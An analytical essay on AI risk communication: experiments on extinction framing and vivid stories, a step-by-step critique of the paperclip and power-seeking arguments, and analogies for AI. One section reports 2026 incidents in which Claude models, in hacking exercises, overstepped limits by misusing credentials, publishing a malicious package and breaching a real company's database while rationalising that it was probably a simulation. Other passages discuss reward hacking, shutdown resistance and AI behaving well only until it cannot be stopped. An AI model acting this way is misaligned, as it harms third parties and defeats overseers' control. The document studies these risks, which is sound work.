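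Four of the five reading packets were neutral explanations, two about language models and two about the recommendation systems behind services such as Netflix. For each technology, the researchers wrote one version that described it in humanlike terms and one that used plainer terms. The humanlike packet on language models told readers that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The plainer packet referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

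The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the same ratio that process tracers use to update their odds:

BF₁₀ = P(data if there is an effect) ÷ P(data if there is no effect)

A Bayes factor of 5 means the data are five times as likely if the wording has an effect as if it has none. BF₀₁ is the inverse of this ratio and measures evidence for no effect. Researchers usually treat values below about 3 in either direction as inconclusive. A Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, which an ordinary significance test can't do.

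The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other. The results for language models alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on one, how AI would compare with human teachers. The researchers point out that small effects could still build up over years of reading about AI.

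The fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained extracts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and serious social harms, including a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The 97 people who read it came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (BF₁₀ = 147,324) and less confidence in safety testing (BF₁₀ = 36.87). Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed (BF₀₁ = 7.01). The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the fear at the centre of most arguments about AI risk.

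Hou and colleagues included this packet to check that one sitting could change anyone's mind, and it did. But they compared readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, not with those of people who had read something else. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed before and after, and everyone got them in the same order, so the change of questions could explain some of the apparent loss of confidence in testing. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable, because participants answered the same question twice. It still doesn't show what the nuclear comparison contributed, because that comparison was one sentence among many alarming ones.

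### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers and journalists think vivid warnings about extinction do harm even if they persuade people. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which argues against the editors, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". It also quotes critics in the Washington Post who complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

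People who make this charge argue that attention and money are limited, so if the public and politicians worry about extinction, they will do less to help people whom AI is hurting now. Researchers have documented that AI systems already reproduce racial and sexual bias, spread misinformation and help people make pornographic deepfakes. Extinction is speculative by comparison. Many critics add that the focus on extinction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss imaginary future machines than the products they sell.

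*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the passages in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ.

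Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines. The last column gives p-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted because they tested many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
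|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | < .01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | < .01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |

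The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, though a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale in June was not significant after adjustment. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the drop of 0.42 points in May fits this pattern, and it did not recur in June with a larger sample. Based on the June figures, any fall in the perceived impact or likelihood of immediate harms was probably smaller than about 0.2 points out of 10. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than an existential catastrophe.

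The article's title is a little too confident, because the results are mixed and the conclusion is only that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

Participants in the experiments can rate every risk highly, but a minister with one slot for a bill can't act on all of them. The results are therefore weak evidence about legislatures, funders or newsrooms, where the critics think most of the distraction happens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the debate, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

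*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the political version of the distraction charge step by step and finds it largely unsupported. Attention to present harms has not fallen as talk of extinction has grown, and has sometimes increased. This is evidence against a severe distraction, but not against a milder one. AI products spread quickly in the same years, so attention to their harms would probably have grown anyway, and might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

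### An evening at Harvard

A few headlines convey little of the argument for AI risk. In March 2026, about 180 people heard a fuller version at Harvard, where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

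Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

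| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. They had given about the same estimates as everyone else before the talk, so a different starting point doesn't explain the larger change. They also became more confident in their answers than other groups did, after roughly an hour on a subject they had known little about. The fall among the experts is based on two people, so it may mean nothing.

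These results show that a sympathetic audience can become more worried in an evening, but they are a poor guide to what the same talk would do elsewhere. Attendees had chosen to hear about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. There was no control group. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may also have given higher answers because they knew what the speaker wanted to hear. The speaker also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares don't hide this, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study.

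Noah Wilson got a similar result much faster in a pilot study. Participants read about catastrophic AI risks for three minutes on average, and 79% said afterwards they had become more concerned. But these were people's own reports of how their views had changed, and someone who has just read a warning may feel expected to say they are more concerned.

### Stories about one person's life

Several of the theories about why pictures spread suggest that people respond more to particular victims than to statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment on this, led by Tabi Ward as an honours project. The team wrote pairs of short texts about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes and AI-designed chemical weapons. One text in each pair followed a single victim and the other gave statistics. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain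 and Australia read one text.

Concern rose after people read either statistics or stories about victims, and slightly more after the stories (b = .06, p = .016). Readers also found the stories more vivid, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent. It was the only one set in the future, which is encouraging for people who want to warn about things that have not happened. The post also recommends analogies that are easy to imagine, such as a "population" of billions of AIs. That advice may be right, but the team did not test analogies against plain arguments.

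Extinction happens to everybody, so it has no single identifiable victim, as a nerve agent can. One way round this is to make the reader the victim. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. The system asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening scene and then suggests short continuations whenever the writer pauses. The researchers tried it on two subjects, neither of them AI risk. In one study, on science funding, participants imagined waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the other, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day.

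The researchers randomly assigned about 1,900 people across the two studies to write such a story, to read an expert's story on the same subject, or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. They measured how close the danger felt to participants and what participants thought about policy. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. An increase of 0.36 would make an average person score higher than about 64% of the comparison group.

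| | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading an expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading an expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The stories made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but they shifted policy attitudes far more on satellites. Making a danger feel real therefore doesn't guarantee support for acting on it, and a campaign that measured only the feeling would have concluded that its two stories worked equally well.

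Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had settled opinions on science funding. News outlets had covered it about 30 times as much as satellite security in the previous two years, and participants' political ideology predicted their views on it better than their views on satellite security. In the science-funding study, attitudes changed mainly among people who knew little about the subject. These findings fit the explanation, but the researchers had also changed the attitude questions between the studies. For science funding, they asked how much American science had benefited the participant and what share of the federal budget should go to medical research. For satellites, they asked about priorities, spending and voting, and answers to such questions may be easier to change.

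If settled opinions make people harder to persuade, warnings about superintelligence should work best on people who haven't yet taken a side. The Harvard newcomers fit that pattern, as do the legislators who had debated childcare for years and resisted a story about it. The warnings would also become less effective as more people make up their minds about AI.

Participants' comments show that vivid detail carries a risk. The 14-month wait helped some people picture the problem, but others didn't believe it. One person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy.

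### How long the effects last

All of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the message. None of the researchers went back to the same people a week or a month later, so the experiments don't show whether the Doomsday readers or the Harvard audience stayed worried. The effects could fade as other news takes over, or they could grow. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's fourth experiment, the metaphor affected which information people wanted next, and the researchers suggested that someone who keeps looking for facts that fit a metaphor may become increasingly convinced by it.

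### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

Opinions matter to a campaign mainly if people act on them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is the wrong subject for getting people to act, because warnings about it had been prominent for three years without producing a mass movement. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want strong laws to prevent it. Two of the four writers work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety.

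Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners need to make AI matter more to voters. Most people favour regulating AI but rank it below problems such as war and unemployment, and when the public doesn't care much about an issue, officials and lobbyists decide it among themselves. They argue that talk of extinction doesn't make voters care more because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can go, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. As evidence, they point out that very few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager, Adam Raine, who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

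They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This is decent evidence that other messages appeal to more people, but it is weaker evidence about which messages lead people to act. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even the least popular could persuade many people. Participants also only chose between messages, though the researchers could have offered them a real petition, so the most popular message might not move anyone to act. Focus groups give a further reason for doubt, because people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to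 retrain.

The psychological explanation also doesn't fit the other experiments well. Extinction headlines led Hoes and Gilardi's participants to rate a catastrophe as more plausible. If people protect themselves by rejecting reminders of death, the headlines should have left participants unmoved or made them more dismissive. Trippenbach and colleagues might reply that people can accept a danger and still avoid thinking about it, and that a survey taken minutes later would not detect this avoidance.

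They also anticipate the objection that nuclear war is an existential threat too, yet the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed one, roused the public. They agree that it did, but answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. Campaigners may compare AI to nuclear weapons partly because people remember what those weapons did and have no similar memory of AI. The comparison becomes less useful as fewer people have that memory.

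Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, offers a different explanation, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". Campaigners have begun to focus more on online video creators. According to the newspaper, wealthy donors had spent the previous decade mostly trying to persuade elite institutions. If so, the lack of a mass movement may only mean that few people tried to build one. Persuading elites can also work to some extent without a mass movement. The Center for AI Safety's statement probably helped Rishi Sunak to talk about extinction, and García Martínez opens her briefings with the statement.

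Supporters of the mobilization argument point to what people do when AI affects them directly. A forum post called *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the largest AI safety protest with small-town data-centre meetings that had to move outdoors to fit everyone in. But residents at such a meeting are worried about one building near their homes, and their council can refuse permission for it. Because no local council can block superintelligence, turnout at AI safety protests might be low even if people found the warning completely convincing.

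The same post cites Seismic survey results in which the share of people concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who also draw on Seismic's research, write that this concern has held steady at around 60%. The figures probably come from different questions, but campaigners would draw opposite conclusions depending on which they relied on.

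Even if concern about jobs and children brings more people into politics, they may not campaign for the laws that Trippenbach and colleagues want. A parent who campaigns to keep chatbots away from children may have no view on superintelligence, and a law that satisfied that parent could place no limits on developing it. Hoes and Gilardi found that ratings of immediate and existential risks formed two statistically separate groups, which suggests that concern about one does not automatically lead to concern about the other. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether people who act on immediate risks go on to support action on existential ones.

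## What the analogies prove and what they leave out

An analogy can persuade people even if its conclusion doesn't follow, so experiments on persuasion can't show whether it is a good argument. To judge that, a reader has to check whether the familiar case supports the conclusion about AI.

### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form that arguments from analogy share. Two things are alike in known respects, the first has some further feature, and so the second plausibly has it too. The conclusion can be false even if the similarities are real. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons.

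Russell's gorilla problem has the same form:

| | Humans and gorillas | AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Humans are more intelligent than gorillas | AI may become more intelligent than humans |
| Known difference | The ancestors of gorillas did not design humans | Developers train and test AI, and can decide not to build it |
| Known difference | Humans evolved to need land and food | AI did not evolve and has no such needs |
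| Inferred similarity | The survival of gorillas depends on what humans decide | The survival of humans may come to depend on what AI does |

Counting similarities and differences doesn't settle whether an inference from analogy is good. Philosophers have never found an acceptable general rule for judging analogies, mainly because so many similarities are irrelevant. In the encyclopedia's example, "has the same colour as" works logically like "has the same length as", and swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would infer that lines of the same length gather in groups.

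The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. The features that the two cases share must be causally connected to the inferred feature, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that cause. According to the encyclopedia, the first requirement is slightly too strict, since a strong correlation can sometimes be enough. Intelligence plausibly helped humans gain power over gorillas, but humans also wanted the forests that gorillas live in. If that was an essential part of the cause, the gorilla problem works as an analogy only if an AI would also have some reason to want what people need, which the paperclip maximizer is meant to supply.

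An analogy can more easily show that an idea is worth investigating than that it is probably true. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He then wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can safely run the experiment that would confirm an analogy about human extinction, so such analogies can justify investigating the danger, but other arguments are also needed to show that it is likely.

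### The paperclip argument in steps

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment and doesn't depend on a resemblance to anything. It depends on its premises, most of which come from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, though he did not number them like this:

1. People could build an AI far more capable than themselves.
2. Such an AI could have almost any final goal, including making as many paperclips as possible.
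3. More resources and fewer threats would help it to make paperclips, as they would help with most other goals.
4. The AI would therefore take all the resources it could and remove any threats, because it values nothing that would count against doing so.
5. It would be powerful enough to succeed.
6. People need some of those resources to live, and could themselves be a threat or a source of material.
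7. Humanity would therefore not survive.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, and the third is the core of instrumental convergence. The argument from the third premise onwards is the same whether somebody chose the goal, as in Bostrom's reading, or nobody did, as in Yudkowsky's.

Bostrom argued that an obvious fix, asking for a limited number of paperclips, doesn't avoid the conclusion. He used 32 paperclips in a footnote and a million in his 2014 book. Suppose the machine scores 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. After making them, it is 99% sure that it counted correctly. More sensors and computers could make it 99.9% sure, which would raise its expected score.

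Expected score if it stops = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Expected score if it acquires more resources and checks again = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

A pure maximizer always picks the higher number, so it checks again for a gain of 0.009. Another round might raise its confidence to 99.99%, for a gain of 0.0009. The future gains can never total more than 0.01, but each is greater than zero, so the machine never has a reason to stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the book's relevant chapter, lists this behavior under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI diverts most resources to infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

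Bostrom attached two conditions to the footnote. Getting more resources must have no relevant drawback for the AI, and no other action may have a higher expected score. Even a small penalty would break the first condition. If the machine lost 0.001 points for each round of checking, it would do the first extra round, which gains 0.009, and skip the second, which gains only 0.0009. A deadline would also help. If the goal were a million paperclips by six o'clock, the machine couldn't change its score after six, although it might still seize many resources before then. The example shows that a limit on quantity isn't enough to make a maximizer safe, but it doesn't show that every limited goal is dangerous.

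### Which premise does the work

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals, which is roughly premise 3. The second is that such agents are likely to pursue power, and the third is that they are likely to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

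The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that AI will seize power therefore has to show that it would have no such competing concerns, or only very weak ones.

In the paperclip story, premise 4 is true because the author made it true. The machine has only one goal, so no other goal gives it a reason to spare the Earth. This makes the story convincing, but it also means we can't learn from the story whether a real AI would be like that. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle this either, since it is only the claim that such a machine is possible.

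Some researchers have tried to fill the gap with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open. For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good, which is one state, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. In four of them, the highest reward is in the room, so the agent avoids shutting down.

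Thorstad objects that the result depends on how someone draws the map. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest of the 12 rewards falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of 12, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Either the danger is easy to fix, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, we can learn little about what an agent will do by counting states.

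Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He uses a more general model than Turner's and concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. But he also proves that it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether money or an army gives an agent more power may depend on its plans.

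*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the narrower fear that AI will resist being switched off and reaches a conclusion close to Thorstad's. It concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions and that the argument from observed behaviour needs substantially more evidence.

### Knowing what people meant

Many people first object that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted this. Hibbard made much the same objection to Yudkowsky's mannequin example, and Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes that others have agreed with Hibbard.

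The usual reply is that a machine can know what people want without wanting it too. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone in a wheelchair has a device that makes any specified outcome happen, and uses it to get their mother out of a burning building. They define success as her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If they rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected AI to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that it concerns how much detail someone would have to build into an AI's goals, regardless of what the AI can understand.

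Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be extremely good at all three and never conclude that paperclips are pointless.

This answers anyone who thinks that intelligence guarantees good goals. It is a weaker answer to people who point out that existing language models seem to understand and follow moral rules. Thorstad tried one of Russell's examples, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the same goal of curing cancer quickly. It suggested sensible research strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

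That is some evidence that a language model wouldn't take the instruction as literally as Russell's machine does. But Thorstad's question made the right answer obvious, and the model only had to say what it would do. The pressure is different when a model is hundreds of steps into a difficult task and can't succeed without breaking the rule.

### Machines trained on human writing

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, thinks the paperclip argument is about the wrong kind of machine. Living things have goals of their own because evolution removed organisms that failed to look after themselves. Language models get their goals from users' prompts, so in his view they have no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources. They also absorb human values along with human knowledge, because both are in their training text. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply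 to them.

Heylighen adds that a perfect maximizer is physically impossible, because the number of possible outcomes in the real world grows so fast that no computer could score them all. He argues that without values to determine which outcomes were relevant, an intelligence would be unable to sort through them.

His point about survival doesn't refute the argument, because Bostrom never assumed a survival instinct. Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch only because it can't fetch coffee when it's switched off. A prompt can also give a system a goal for the duration of a task. Tarsney notes that language models aren't particularly goal-directed on their own, but developers build them into agents that plan and carry out a user's objective.

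A machine doesn't have to be a perfect maximizer to pursue the wrong thing. Heylighen himself discusses reward hacking, in which an AI finds a loophole in the measure of success. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because its designers rewarded it for having few visibly dry tomatoes.

Heylighen's best point is that a language model's goals are unlikely to be arbitrary. A model trained on most of what people have written about murder is unlikely to treat a person and a lump of iron as equivalent. That makes premises 2 and 4 less useful for predicting what today's models will do. It doesn't show that learned values will always override a conflicting task, and Heylighen doesn't think they will. He thinks the real problem of alignment is getting models to apply these values intelligently.

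### The need for overwhelming power

Most people who retell the paperclip story leave out Bostrom's qualifications. He drew his most extreme conclusions about an AI with no serious rivals. He accepted that gathering resources might not be worthwhile for an AI competing with others of similar strength, and wrote that the strategic questions were not yet fully understood.

In the million-paperclip example, even a small chance of being stopped can change what the machine does. Suppose that if it starts seizing resources, there is a chance *r* that people will notice, switch it off and melt down the paperclips. Its expected score is then (1 − *r*) × 0.999, which is higher than the 0.99 it would get by stopping only if *r* is below about 0.9%. If *r* were 2%, the machine would leave people alone, even though paperclips are its only goal.

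Tarsney reaches a similar result in his more general model. The idea that many different goals give agents a reason to seek power predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on premise 5, because a weak AI has less reason to seek power.

An AI that leaves people alone only because they might stop it will change its behaviour once they can't. Bostrom predicted that the behaviour of such an AI "would instantly take a sinister turn" when cooperation no longer served its goal. If he is right, the good behaviour of weak systems is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave. This makes the argument harder to refute, but it also leaves people who believe it with little evidence that today's well-behaved systems are hiding anything.

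### What AI models did in 2026

Parts of the argument can be compared with what AI models have actually done. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident and examined the models' reasoning.

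In an exercise, each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most software for the language Python. Its aim was for the target to install the package.

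The model needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It then found a free email service and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter a real security company's database.

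This resembles the paperclip story in two ways. The model did harm, without any sign of malice, to finish a trivial task. It also went after money, a phone number and credentials, which nobody had told it to get, because they were useful for the task. We would expect this if premise 3 and a mild version of premise 4 were true.

But the model looked for what its plan required and didn't gather resources without limit. It looked for money only so it could buy a phone number. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other AI systems and no attempt to hide evidence.

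A paperclip maximizer would use people despite knowing they were real, but this model's behavior also depended to some extent on whether its victims appeared to be real. Anthropic's researchers replayed the incident from points before the harm began and changed what the model saw. When they added strong hints that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this rose from about 11% to 88% at one of those points, but it carried on about as often as before. When they added a line explicitly saying that the target was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

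The paperclip story also has nothing like the model's excuses, because a maximizer has no scruples and so would have no need to rationalize. At one point the model wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not okay. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation and continued. The researchers showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 seems to have had the moral knowledge that Thorstad found in GPT-4o, but that knowledge didn't stop it from continuing.

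Anthropic found no single cause for this biased reasoning, but it concluded that it had made a mistake in training by leaving out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It chose the resulting version partly because employees found it much more usable. The paperclip story leaves out the possibility of a company weighing safety against convenience, which may be one of the more important concerns.

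In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. All three had a task to complete, so having a goal can't by itself explain the difference, which probably comes from training. The rates themselves are less reliable, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved correctly expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake.

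The incidents are good evidence that a capable system may do serious harm to complete a trivial task. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, since the models were instructed to hack something and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate. The incidents don't test whether an AI would seek, or could get, enough power to threaten humanity.

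### Nuclear weapons and races

The other main pictures are analogies in the strict sense, so Hesse's test applies to them directly. Each draws attention to some features of AI and away from others, and makes certain policies look natural.

| Picture | What it highlights | What it hides | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The scale of the possible harm, and the need for governments to cooperate | AI can act without an order, is easy to copy and has mostly peaceful uses | Treaties, inspections and control of key supplies |
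| Race | Pressure from rivals | Nobody knows where the finish line is, and everyone can lose | Subsidies, fewer rules and export controls |
| Tool | The responsibility of users, and the need for reliability | AI can choose its own means over hundreds of steps | Product standards, training for users and liability |
| Stochastic parrot | Fluent mistakes, copied prejudice and people's habit of seeing a mind behind words | What a system can do whether or not it understands | Openness about training data, and labels on AI text |
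| Normal technology | Slow adoption and the strength of existing institutions | Accidents that happen before a product is on sale | Sector regulators, incident reporting and better defences |

The Center for AI Safety's statement takes the danger of AI for granted and doesn't use nuclear war as evidence for it. For a reader who doubts the danger, the only reason to change their mind is the names of the people who signed.

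The comparison matters more when someone uses it to recommend a policy. The argument is that treaties have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, so they could also limit dangerous AI. Applying Hesse's test means asking why the nuclear treaties worked. One reason is that bomb fuel is scarce and takes large, conspicuous plants to make. Training the most capable AI models also takes scarce chips and very large data centres, so the analogy gives some support to controls on training. It gives much less support to controls on a model that has already leaked, because a model, unlike uranium, can be copied by anyone who has the file.

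Deterrence also applies poorly to AI. A government that controls its weapons may hold back because it fears retaliation, but that threat does little to prevent an accident the government didn't foresee, and it has no obvious effect on a machine that nobody controls.

The race analogy is more accurate about how companies and governments behave than about what they stand to gain. In an ordinary race, a runner who speeds up improves their chances and doesn't endanger the spectators. But suppose a country values winning the AI race at 10 points and losing control of AI at −100, whoever built it. If rushing raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, it gains 2 points on average. If rushing also raises the chance of losing control from 1% to 4%, it loses 3. By its own standards, the country would do better to slow down. The numbers are invented, but the word "race" leaves out the added risk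 of losing control, which is why Mark Beall had to tell Congress that there were two races.

Treating AI development as a race can also create evidence that it is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched, and quotes the historian Nancy Stepan's remark that people then construct "data that conform to it". A government that believes it is in a race will hurry, and its rivals will reasonably take its haste as proof of a race.

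### Tools, parrots and normal technology

Reassuring analogies also leave things out. Heylighen offers a scholarly version of "AI is just a tool" when he argues that a language model's goals come from its users. The 2026 incidents partly support him, since the goal in each case came from the instructions. But Mythos 5 chose the means itself, including looking for a phone number, over nearly 1,900 actions with nobody guiding it between steps. The tool analogy correctly implies that people remain responsible for what an AI does on their instructions, but it wrongly suggests that a careful user will always know what the AI will do.

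The stochastic parrot analogy is strongest as a comment on readers. People who hear fluent speech tend to assume there is a mind behind it, and with a parrot they would be wrong. But it would be a mistake to infer that a system without understanding can't do anything dangerous. A parrot is harmless because it can't do much besides talk, not because it doesn't understand what it says. When Mythos 5 entered a security company's database, the company had the same problem whether or not the model understood anything.

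"Normal technology" makes a more careful claim than the other two. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and if AI spreads in the same way, people will have time to adapt. The incidents give some support to its case for ordinary defences. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security firms that were checking new software, and PyPI removed the package within an hour.

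On the other hand, all four incidents happened during testing, and slow adoption protects people only from products that have to be adopted before they can do harm. The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and Anthropic didn't identify it until August, which is a long time to miss something it is supposed to be watching. Whether AI is a normal technology may depend on whether this kind of monitoring improves faster than the systems do.

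### Why use analogies at all

Every one of these pictures misleads somebody, but if writers stuck to the technical claims, people without technical training would still have some picture of AI. It might come from a film, or from a chatbot that was only useful for recipes. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, thousands of Americans completed the sentence "AI is like ___" with no help from campaigners.

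Analogies can also quickly transfer knowledge from a familiar subject to a new one because, as Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy*, the same relations can hold between very different things. King Midas and a badly specified AI look nothing alike, but someone who knows the myth can grasp in a few seconds that getting exactly what you asked for can be a disaster, and can then ask whether AI systems really take requests so literally.

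Without analogies, most listeners would have to rely on authority. They could count the famous names on a statement, but other experts disagree, and a legislator has no way to check Turner's theorem or Thorstad's reply to it. An analogy gives listeners something they can argue with. When Ritchie Torres asked whether the Manhattan Project was a false analogy for AI, Jack Clark could answer that private companies had built the technology this time, and everyone in the room could judge whether that mattered.

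## Thought experiments and laboratory tests retold as events

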